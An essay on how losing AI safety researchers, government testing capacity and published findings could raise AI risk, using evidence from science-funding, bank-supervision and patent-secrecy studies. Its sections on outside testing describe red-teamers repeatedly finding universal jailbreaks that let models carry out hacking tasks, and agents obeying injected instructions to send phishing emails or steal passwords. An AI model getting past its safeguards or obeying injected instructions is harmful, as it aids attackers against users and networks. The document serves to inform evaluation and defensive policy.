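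Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied laboratories that depended on a single R01, a common type of NIH grant. Renewal money for these grants sometimes arrives late. The study compared how staff careers changed in labs with a funding gap of more than 30 days and in labs without one. It linked data from 33 universities, which receive about a third of federal research money, to tax and earnings records (Good Science Project, *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*).

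A gap in grant funding raised the chance that a lab's staff were no longer working in the US by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase. About half of the people who stopped working in the US because of a gap appear to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish. All of these labs eventually got their grants renewed, so a permanent cut would probably do more damage.

Funding lapses affected junior researchers in one-grant labs the most. *Science, interrupted* reports that a year after a lapse, these researchers were less likely to be on any grant's payroll than counterparts whose funding had continued. The gap was 13 percentage points for postgraduate researchers, 6 for graduate students and 5 for research staff. Labs with several grants lost fewer people or none.

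The closest equivalent in AI safety is an independent researcher or small nonprofit dependent on one grant. The Long-Term Future Fund supported many such people before its giving fell in 2025. AI safety researchers can probably find well-paid work more easily than biologists can, so a funding gap is less likely to leave them unemployed. It may be more likely to lead them to take jobs making AI systems more capable, which is also a loss to safety but would not appear in employment records.

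In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed just over 5,000 co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career, and compared them with similar co-authors of scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. Each scientist who died had nearly 50 co-authors in the study on average, so their combined loss equaled the output of two to four typical co-authors, in addition to the loss of the scientist's own work. Output fell more among co-authors who worked on topics similar to the scientist's, while living nearby made less difference. This suggests that the decline came mainly from losing the scientist's ideas.

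A safety leader who changes employers can still share ideas and publish, within confidentiality limits, so most of the company moves should do less harm than these deaths did. Leaders can also hold a field back. In a 2019 follow-up, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star scientist died, scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more in the star's specialty, and their extra papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. AI safety probably has less to gain from losing its leaders, because newcomers already write most of its conference papers.

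Losing researchers can do more lasting damage than losing buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) studied university departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics in Germany and Austria, comparing the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwanted scientists with those of later Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, partly because departments that lost their best people went on to hire weaker ones.

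A similar decline could affect a safety team that loses its most respected members, because good researchers want to work with one another. But the half century that the decline lasted in Germany is a poor forecast for AI safety, because German universities went through a dictatorship and a war, while safety organizations recruit from a growing international pool. The gap in importance between researchers and equipment may also be smaller in AI. A mathematician in 1935 needed little more than a library, but many safety experiments require large amounts of computing power or access to a particular model.

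The dismissals also did far more harm to German universities than to science as a whole, because many of the scientists continued their work abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in 2014 that US patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemistry where émigrés from Germany worked. Similarly, a researcher who leaves the US center for the UK institute or Anthropic may be just as productive there, but the US government would lose that person's advice when deciding what to do about a dangerous model.

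## Loss of capacity to test AI models

Losing experienced staff soon weakens testing bodies, because they must do a lot of skilled work in the short time before a model's release. Their tests allow developers to fix weaknesses in time, but if they are short of staff, time, computing power or access, the model may be released with weaknesses they would otherwise have found.

### How an outside evaluation works

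For the GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, OpenAI gave the UK institute far more access than customers get. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the models, the testers saw the exact wording of the rules that the safeguards enforce, the written reasoning of the AI monitor that blocks harmful answers, and live feedback on how the filters had classified each message. This information lets testers see why an attack failed and adjust the next one. Without it, they have to guess and may miss a weakness that a patient attacker would eventually find.

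Testers also need tasks that resemble the harm they are worried about. To measure hacking ability, the UK institute builds simulated computer networks with planted weaknesses and tells an AI agent to break in. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, completed it in 7 of 10 attempts. Testers learn little about how much more dangerous the next model is from a test that models usually pass, so the institute now also uses a network with some basic defenses, such as antivirus software on every machine. GPT-5.6 Sol got no further than step 21 of 23 on that network, which it reached in 3 of 10 attempts. An institute without the engineers to build harder tests would soon be unable to tell how new models differ in ability.

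Testers need enough computing power to run each test several times, because an agent's success varies from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.5, the previous model, completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. If both models' measured success rates are accurate, testers who could run only one attempt with each model would have had a 44% chance of seeing no improvement. Testers would also tend to underestimate the danger if they had to restrict how much text the models could process. The UK institute's testers expected models to do better on these networks with a higher limit.

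After a test, staff have to interpret the results. Evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. A short-staffed team can still produce scores, but it will know less about what they mean.

Testers attack a model's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to help with something it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new trick each time. If the testers find one, they send the details to the developer, whose engineers reproduce the attack and change the safeguards. The testers then attack again.

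The UK institute and OpenAI went through this cycle several times with GPT-5.6. In every round, the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some of these let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

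The repeated discoveries suggest that each fix stopped particular attacks but left a broader weakness in place. Testers with time for only one round would have reported a jailbreak and heard that OpenAI had fixed it, without learning that other attacks still worked.

### What skill and time add

Two outside groups tested the final version of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. One group, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of that group's harmful single requests. The other group, the UK institute, developed its own jailbreak within a few hours and got the model to answer single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A testing body that had lost its best attackers and could only run known jailbreaks might have concluded that these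 safeguards were close to perfect.

A public contest had a similar result. Participants made about 100,000 attempts to break very similar safeguards on another model, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. However, the contest was harder than the institute's first test, because participants had to make the model complete whole hacking tasks and couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after the filters blocked them. Some of the difference in results therefore comes from the rules, not the testers' skill.

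After about two more days, the UK testers had extended their jailbreak so that it sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, but they could not yet get the model to complete long attacks reliably. They described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window" and were still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which a test lasting two or three days cannot confirm. A private tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days just to adapt one jailbreak from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version.

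OpenAI gave four private testing organizations more time, with access to GPT-5.6 from June 3, over a month before its release on July 9. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything they found. Two releases by two companies are too few to show that testing periods are shrinking across the industry. But the short testing period for Fable 5 meant that Anthropic had to launch the model before anyone outside the company knew how far the new jailbreak could go.

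Testers can also lose access to a model altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute therefore could not examine the model while Anthropic was still finishing the safeguards. The damage may be limited, since only selected US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and neither side said their cooperation had ended.

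### The US center and the UK institute

In July 2026, the UK government's testing institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the US government's testing center, according to Transformer. In November, ABC News put the institute's budget at about eight times the center's.

The two ratios differ mainly because of a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for the US center for fiscal year 2026. The center also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The appropriation plus half the loan is about $15 million a year, the figure that Transformer and IFP use. ABC News counts only the appropriation. Both ratios imply a similar UK budget, either $80 million (eight times $10 million) or $90 million (six times $15 million). Fiscal year 2026 ended in September, so $10 million may now be the better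 guide to the US center's budget, unless the government has replaced the loan.

If the UK institute has six times the money and three times the staff, it has about twice as much money per employee. It can spend the difference on computing power, outside contracts or higher pay.

Transformer also reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The documents largely support this, as each has four sections on the UK institute's tests and none on the US center's. Most of these sections cover what the models can do or how they behave, and the vulnerabilities appear mainly in each document's one section on safeguards. OpenAI's describes universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, while Anthropic's describes one jailbreak that the testers later extended. Even if the unnamed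 group that tested Fable 5 were the US center, Transformer's claim would still hold, because that group found no weakness.

The contrast was smaller a few months earlier, when OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 included one section on cyber evaluations by the US center and another on evaluations by the UK institute. Lack of money cannot explain why the center was missing from OpenAI's next system card, because its budget was the same in April as in July. A more likely reason is the administration's decision in June to stop the center publishing its assessments. According to Transformer, the center also seems to have tested Anthropic's new model in June, although Anthropic's system card has no section on that testing. System cards are therefore a poor measure of how much testing the center does.

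Even with a perfect count of vulnerabilities, a comparison of only two bodies could not show that the UK institute finds more because it has more money. The institute and the center also differ in leadership, publication rules and influence within government. For example, the institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, while the center had three directors in the first seven months of 2026. Developers decide how much access each body gets. The institute's larger budget may also be a result of its findings, since a body that finds important flaws can more easily ask for more money.

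### What a fully funded US center would cost

IFP estimates that the US center would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it on AI readiness. IFP listed the center's tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's 2025 announcement, and estimated how many people each would take. It consulted members of leading evaluation organizations and compared its staffing estimates with the size of bodies such as the UK institute. It assumed that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 plus other employment costs.

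Developing tests and standards is the largest item, at $24.6 million. Monitoring AI progress and running the tests would cost $13.7 million. Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries would cost $10.2 million, and bringing in AI experts would cost $3.5 million. These four items total $52 million, and the other $32 million would pay for managers and support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing power. Judging by its staff costs, the center would have about 185 employees, compared with slightly over 20 in November 2025.

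IFP also estimated that a minimal center would cost $26 million a year. It could test new models for the most serious cyber, chemical and biological dangers, but would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies, industry or other governments. The center's actual budget is 40–60% of that amount.

The estimate may be too low for test development. IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so the staff who built them could move on to other work. OpenAI's experience suggests that tests may need updates sooner. It built its current set of hacking challenges from 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from earlier in 2026, rarely solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol now scores 96.7% on them.

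The budget for computing power also looks modest. IFP sets it at 8% of staff costs and overhead, or just under $6 million. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one widely used AI chip for an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, which is about a quarter of the imagined center's yearly computing budget and 14% of all the funding Congress gives the real center.

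IFP wants Congress to give the center more money, but others can check its calculation. The calculation estimates the cost of doing the assigned work, not how much that work would reduce risk.

### Whether voluntary tests change anything

No law requires US developers to let either institute test their models or to act on the results, so testing reduces the risk only if they choose to do both.

But developers do act on some findings. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to the UK institute's reports, even though it was also running its own large search and paying private testers. In 2025, both institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies strengthened their defenses as a result. Ticong reports that Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, along with unreleased versions and internal security information. Companies have good reason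 to cooperate, because a jailbreak that criminals find first can hurt customers and embarrass the company.

Fixing a single jailbreak can also make a real difference. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards running. After OpenAI made further changes, the same jailbreak let the attacker complete none. OpenAI found this jailbreak itself, but fixing one found by outsiders works the same way. Attackers can still find other jailbreaks after a fix, so overall risk falls by less than the success rate of the fixed one.

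Governments can also act on findings using powers they already have. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic published its system card, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to people outside the US and to foreign nationals inside it. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that security research had prompted the order. The US center's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which Transformer describes as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Losing those tests might therefore not have changed what the government did in June, but officials would have had less evidence of their own if they had wanted to check the research.

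The objection is stronger for releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 although the UK institute expected to find more jailbreaks, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 while the institute was still testing it. Voluntary testing appears to improve a model's safeguards more than it affects whether or when the model is released. A developer can also avoid an unwelcome result by withholding access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, because companies now either test their own models or choose who does. Under such a system, cutting the testers' capacity would probably do more harm than it does today, since their findings would have more influence.

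### When savings banks lost their supervisors

One harm from losing testers is that fewer flaws get found. A study of American savings banks in the 1980s suggests a second harm, that companies take more risks when they know nobody is watching. The study also avoids the problem of comparing only two institutions.

In 1983, a federal office that supervised savings banks in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. It moved because Dallas had a better airport, a reason unrelated to the health of the banks. The move happened within months, the relocation terms were poor, and 37 of the supervision division's 48 employees resigned. Only two of those who remained were field supervisors, and they shared responsibility for almost 500 savings banks. In later years of the savings and loan crisis, supervisors normally had no more than three banks each.

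The move created a natural experiment, because banks in these states lost most of their supervision while the rules stayed the same. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered savings banks in the district with similar banks elsewhere, before and after the move. It measured risk by the share of a bank's assets in commercial property, construction loans and similar investments, which savings banks had only recently been allowed to hold in large amounts. In the year before the move, this share had followed the same trend in both groups.

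After adjustment for differences between banks and local economies, the share rose on average by about 3.5 percentage points more in the affected district following the move. By the end of 1985, the gap exceeded 7 points. The affected banks' assets also grew 15–21% more. The additional risk-taking stopped in early 1986, when 250 supervisors and examiners arrived from other districts for a six-week inspection campaign.

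The banks' own reports did not show the danger. Their core capital fell by about 1% of assets, but their reported capital, the funds meant to absorb losses, rose slightly relative to assets compared with other banks because of accounting devices such as counting goodwill. If outsiders could no longer check, AI developers could similarly publish reassuring safety results while their real precautions weakened.

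Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the riskier behavior raised a bank's chance of failing by about 5 percentage points, from a base of 26%. That amounts to roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough because it assumes that risky assets and failure were linked in the affected district as they were in other districts. Failures in the affected district also cost the fund more, partly because insolvent banks took longer to close.

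Low oil prices hurt the Texas economy in the same decade, but they probably don't explain these results, because savings banks in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighboring Missouri. Commercial banks in the affected district had a different supervisor and showed no similar change. The loss of supervisors therefore probably caused the risk-taking. The journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same conclusion.

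These numbers allow a crude estimate of how strongly risk responds to oversight. The chance of failure rose by about a fifth, while the division lost 77% of its staff and examinations per bank fell by 28%. This gives an elasticity of roughly 0.3 if oversight is measured by staff, or 0.7 if it is measured by examinations. The lower value is probably closer, because many of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day, so oversight fell by more than 28%.

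Losing voluntary AI testers could easily have a smaller effect than losing bank supervisors did. Bank supervisors could demand corrections, backed by federal enforcement powers, while the US center and the UK institute can only report what they find. Few others were watching the savings banks when they lost their supervisors, whereas the UK institute and private testers would still examine many of the same models if the US center stopped testing. The savings banks also had an unusually strong reason to gamble, because many had little capital left to lose and the government insured their depositors.

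In other ways, the harm could be greater. A bank manager knew that a construction loan was risky and made it anyway, but an AI developer may not know that its safeguards have a weakness until someone finds it. Losing testers therefore leaves developers with less information about their safeguards, as well as less discipline. When the banking authorities saw the damage, they could borrow 250 trained people from other districts, but no comparable reserve of AI testers exists. Insurance could repay the depositors of a failed bank, but nothing similar could undo a deadly biological attack that a developer's safeguards failed to prevent.

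## Fewer published methods and findings

When testers report a flaw privately, the developer can fix its model, but other companies whose models share the flaw don't learn about it. Publishing the finding makes it available to everyone who builds, buys or studies AI models. Limits on publishing can therefore raise AI risk even if every researcher keeps their job.

### How a published method spreads

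Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as a safety method and is now a standard part of training chatbots. In June 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. A model learned to predict people's choices, and the robot learned to do what that model scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula, from about 900 comparisons.

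OpenAI researchers applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models in 2019, and the company used it in a commercial product, InstructGPT, in January 2022. Anthropic described its own version that April and released the comparison data. DeepMind used RLHF in a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Meta used it for Llama 2 in July 2023, six years after the first paper on the method.

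RLHF also spread through people who had worked on it. DeepMind staff had helped write the first paper, and some of its OpenAI authors later helped found Anthropic, so both companies already employed people who knew the method well. Meta had no part in the original work, so its use of RLHF is better evidence for the value of publishing. Companies also had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF, because it makes models more helpful to users (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). A method that only added costs would probably spread more slowly.

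Published failures are useful too. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. A simpler technique detected harmful requests better, so the team gave the tool lower priority. Other groups planning similar projects could change their plans before spending months on them.

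Outsiders can also correct a method before many people rely on it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US center CAISI, invited comments by March 31, 2026 on draft advice for testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings from its researchers' own work on how reliably AI agents perform.

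A public test lets everyone compare models on the same measure. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The UK institute and the US center ran it on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 32%. GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, scored 24%, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai published a score on the same test when it released its next model.

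Most published safety research appears where model developers are likely to see it. Of the papers Silva confirmed as safety research, 97% came from mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing, and only 63 came from the three ethics conferences in the study.

### The US center's reports on DeepSeek

In September 2025, the US center, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation compared them with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

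The security tests had the clearest practical value. In a simulated environment, testers gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading US models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

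The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. One US model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost. The announcement was partly promotional, and in it Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." The sponsor's interest in the result gave readers good reason to want the details of the tests.

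The May 2026 report covered capabilities and cost, but not security or propaganda. In it, CAISI (2026) estimated that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the best US models. In DeepSeek's own results, the model had matched US models that were only about two months old.

To compare models across different tests, the center used the test results to estimate an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each task. A model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + exp(δ − θ)), so it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The center then converted the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

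The center published enough detail for outsiders to judge much of this work. It named the benchmarks, described how it ran the models and said it had chosen its tests before seeing the results. Its staff reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check they had set the model up correctly. They also warned that their scores on a well-known coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

DeepSeek's model looked weaker mainly on tests that the company left out of its own report. One was the center's private programming test, on which V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a public science test, they scored 90% and 91%. DeepSeek may have selected tests that suited its model, or some of the public questions may have been in the model's training data. The private test avoids the second problem, but nobody outside the center can rerun it.

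The center's staff also built on other people's published work. They ran some of the tests with Inspect, a tool the UK institute had released publicly, and used a science benchmark from OpenAI. Without such material, a center with about 20 staff would have had to build much more itself.

Private reporting would not have worked well for these models because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Anyone can run them without contacting the company, so a confidential warning to DeepSeek would not reach those users. Republican senator Ted Budd argued in a letter that the center's published findings help researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). For example, a company choosing a model for its customer service agent could see from the findings how easily an attacker might take over that agent.

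### What readers lose when reports stop

The June 2026 order to stop the center's public reports did not end them all. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped releasing its research, but NIST's list of the center's publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released in late August. The list also has a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, which is open for comment until February 2027.

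However, some kinds of findings are no longer published. The full report on GLM-5.2 lists capabilities, security and safeguards as its subjects, but not the propaganda tests of September 2025. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna complained that this omission left the US government with a critical gap in judging Chinese models. The government could still run the tests privately.

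The recent model evaluations on NIST's list all cover Chinese models. So if the center finds a flaw in an American model, other companies whose models may share the flaw depend on the developer to disclose it.

If the remaining reports stopped, buyers would have to rely more on developers' own results, which made V4 Pro look six months more advanced than the center's results did. Researchers would also lose a consistent series of measurements. The center's May trend chart combined 16 benchmarks and 35 models. A university team with different tests could not simply add the next model to that chart, so researchers would find it harder to tell whether the gap between Chinese and American models was closing.

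### How much safety work companies publish

Delaney and colleagues searched company websites and a large collection of preprints, and counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback, and 24% were about interpretability. Only one was about building small examples of deceptive or otherwise misaligned models for testing safety methods. None dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy AI or with the dangers of AI systems interacting.

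The newest counts come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report in which outside experts grade AI companies. The counts include technical research relevant to extreme risks, but not model cards or research on hallucinations.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
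| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Among the other five companies, the total rose from 22 in 2023 to 40 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. It would reach about 58 in 2026 at the pace of that year's first five months. Small changes mean little, partly because the institute took over the list from another compiler in mid-2025. But these figures show no sign that companies as a group are publishing less safety research. Anthropic wrote almost half of the 2025 papers, so the supply depends heavily on one company.

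Public safety research has grown faster outside these companies. The companies' output nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while safety's share of the conference papers in Silva's study more than quadrupled. *Brainrot* (2026), which uses a broader definition, counts about 600 safety papers at leading conferences in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. But developers increasingly withhold details of their most capable models, such as the size of the training data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Without those details, outside researchers may be unable to tell why a safety method works on one model and fails on another.

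Google DeepMind tightened its publishing rules before these latest counts. In April 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists as saying that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind said it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

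These rules seem mainly intended to protect commercial advantages. DeepMind's total output of generative AI papers had already fallen between 2020 and 2024, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Its safety papers fell only from 11 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, and the 7 published in early 2026 suggest a recovery.

Which results a company withholds may matter more than how many. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A company that publishes ten reassuring results and withholds two worrying ones still appears to publish plenty, but readers will think its models are safer than they are. DeepMind did publish its interpretability team's disappointing results, but these concerned a research tool, and a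 company has more to lose from publishing flaws in a product.

Research can go unpublished for reasons other than embarrassment. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing some safety methods could help competitors or foreign governments, and that researchers may not want to write a paper.

### What happened when governments restricted knowledge

No one has measured what AI safety loses when findings stay secret, but the US patent system provides a natural experiment. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, which stopped them from disclosing their work or filing abroad. The orders were concentrated in areas such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, but one from 1945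 for only a few months.

Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a think tank's summary of research by the economist Daniel Gross. If the inventions were otherwise similar, each extra year of secrecy reduced later work that built on them by roughly 3%. In the first version of the study, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), Gross also found that follow-on inventions came later and that fewer newcomers started patenting.

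Some effects of the secrecy continued after it ended. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that companies whose inventions had become secret moved their patenting into other areas of technology, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. The secrecy orders also made inventions harder to turn into products, but they appear to have achieved their main purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

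AI safety researchers might similarly avoid topics they don't expect to be able to publish on, especially if they need papers to get their next job. The 3% figure could easily be too low for AI, because a method for testing a language model may be out of date within a year or two, whereas engineers still had a use for a five-year-old radar design in 1945. On the other hand, several groups often work on the same AI safety problem, so one may soon rediscover what another has kept secret.

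Limits on research funding can also slow the spread of knowledge. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. *Growing Stem Cells* (Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, 2012) used citations to measure how much scientists built on earlier discoveries in the field. It compared the US trend with trends abroad and in similar areas of biology that the policy did not affect.

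After the policy began, US research on these cells fell 35–40% below the level the comparison predicted, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came mainly from scientists at elite US institutions and those with foreign partners, probably because they could more easily find other money or use cell lines the federal government would not fund.

If developers or governments restricted access to models or methods, AI safety research might recover unevenly, as US stem cell research did after the 2001 limits on federal funding. A researcher at a leading university could work with the UK AI Security Institute or an AI company, but one at a small college might have no such option. A complete ban on publishing a finding would be harder to work around than the stem cell policy, which left privately funded research legal.

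### Findings that could help attackers

An information hazard is harm that can result from spreading true information. In AI safety, the clearest example is a working jailbreak, since anyone who reads it can copy it until the developer blocks it. A detailed account of how a company's filters detect dangerous requests could also help people get around them. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively safe to publish, but think it is better to keep some work on resisting attacks private. Test scores are usually less dangerous to publish, although criminals can use them to choose a model.

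Secrecy may have helped in nuclear physics. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reports that before and during the Second World War, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld results that could have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. German scientists had measured impure graphite and wrongly dismissed the material, which is common and can keep a reactor's chain reaction going by slowing down neutrons. They relied on scarce heavy water instead. The unpublished American results could have revealed their mistake. But the discovery of nuclear fission was already public, so the physicists could hide only some of what Germany needed.

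Keeping a finding secret helps most when it is specific and hard to rediscover. UK testers took only a few hours to find a new jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, so other experts could probably do the same without reading about it. Less skilled attackers might never find it on their own, so publishing it would make a real difference to them.

Researchers can often keep much of the benefit by delaying publication. In software security, they usually tell the maker about a flaw first and publish the details after a fix or a set period, often 90 days. Gross's figures imply that a 90-day delay would reduce follow-on work by less than 1%. Even if the loss were several times larger in AI, a delay could be worthwhile when a fix is on the way. The argument for waiting is weaker if the developer cannot fix the flaw, because users who know about it can at least avoid the model.

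Testers can also publish a result without the details needed to repeat the attack. The assessment of Kimi K3 by the UK institute and the US center reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment did not include the attacks. It was published four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights, which gave network defenders a little time to prepare.

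Developers can delay or restrict the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks to test GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their strongest models for cyberattacks. Registration can stay in place for as long as the danger lasts, but Z.ai's delay helped only through what people did in those two weeks, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can get around its safeguards.

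Some companies show sensitive findings to a few trusted outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's policy requires at least one external reviewer to examine a risk report on highly capable models if the public version omits important information. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must remove for legal reasons, and judges whether the other omissions were justified. OpenAI's policy does not require the company to notify any outside body if testing shows that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. An external reviewer can catch a mistake or a misleading omission, but other developers cannot use the withheld findings to make their own models safer.

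## Ways safety research can add to risk

Safety research can add to risk when people misuse its findings, as criminals might with a published jailbreak. Even without misuse, it can speed up AI development, put careful companies at a disadvantage, cause accidents or give people too much confidence in a model. A cut in safety research that mainly removed work of this kind could leave the risk unchanged or even lower it.

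### Safety methods that make AI more useful

After the first stage of its training, a language model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give answers that people prefer. RLHF began as a safety method, but it also made chatbots far more useful to customers. This is an example of capability spillover, a gain in what AI systems can do that comes from safety work.

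Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the work did more good than harm. More ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, build on RLHF, so researchers needed a working version first. He thought the work did little to speed up AI development, because companies could have gotten most of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and would have developed RLHF eventually. His "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

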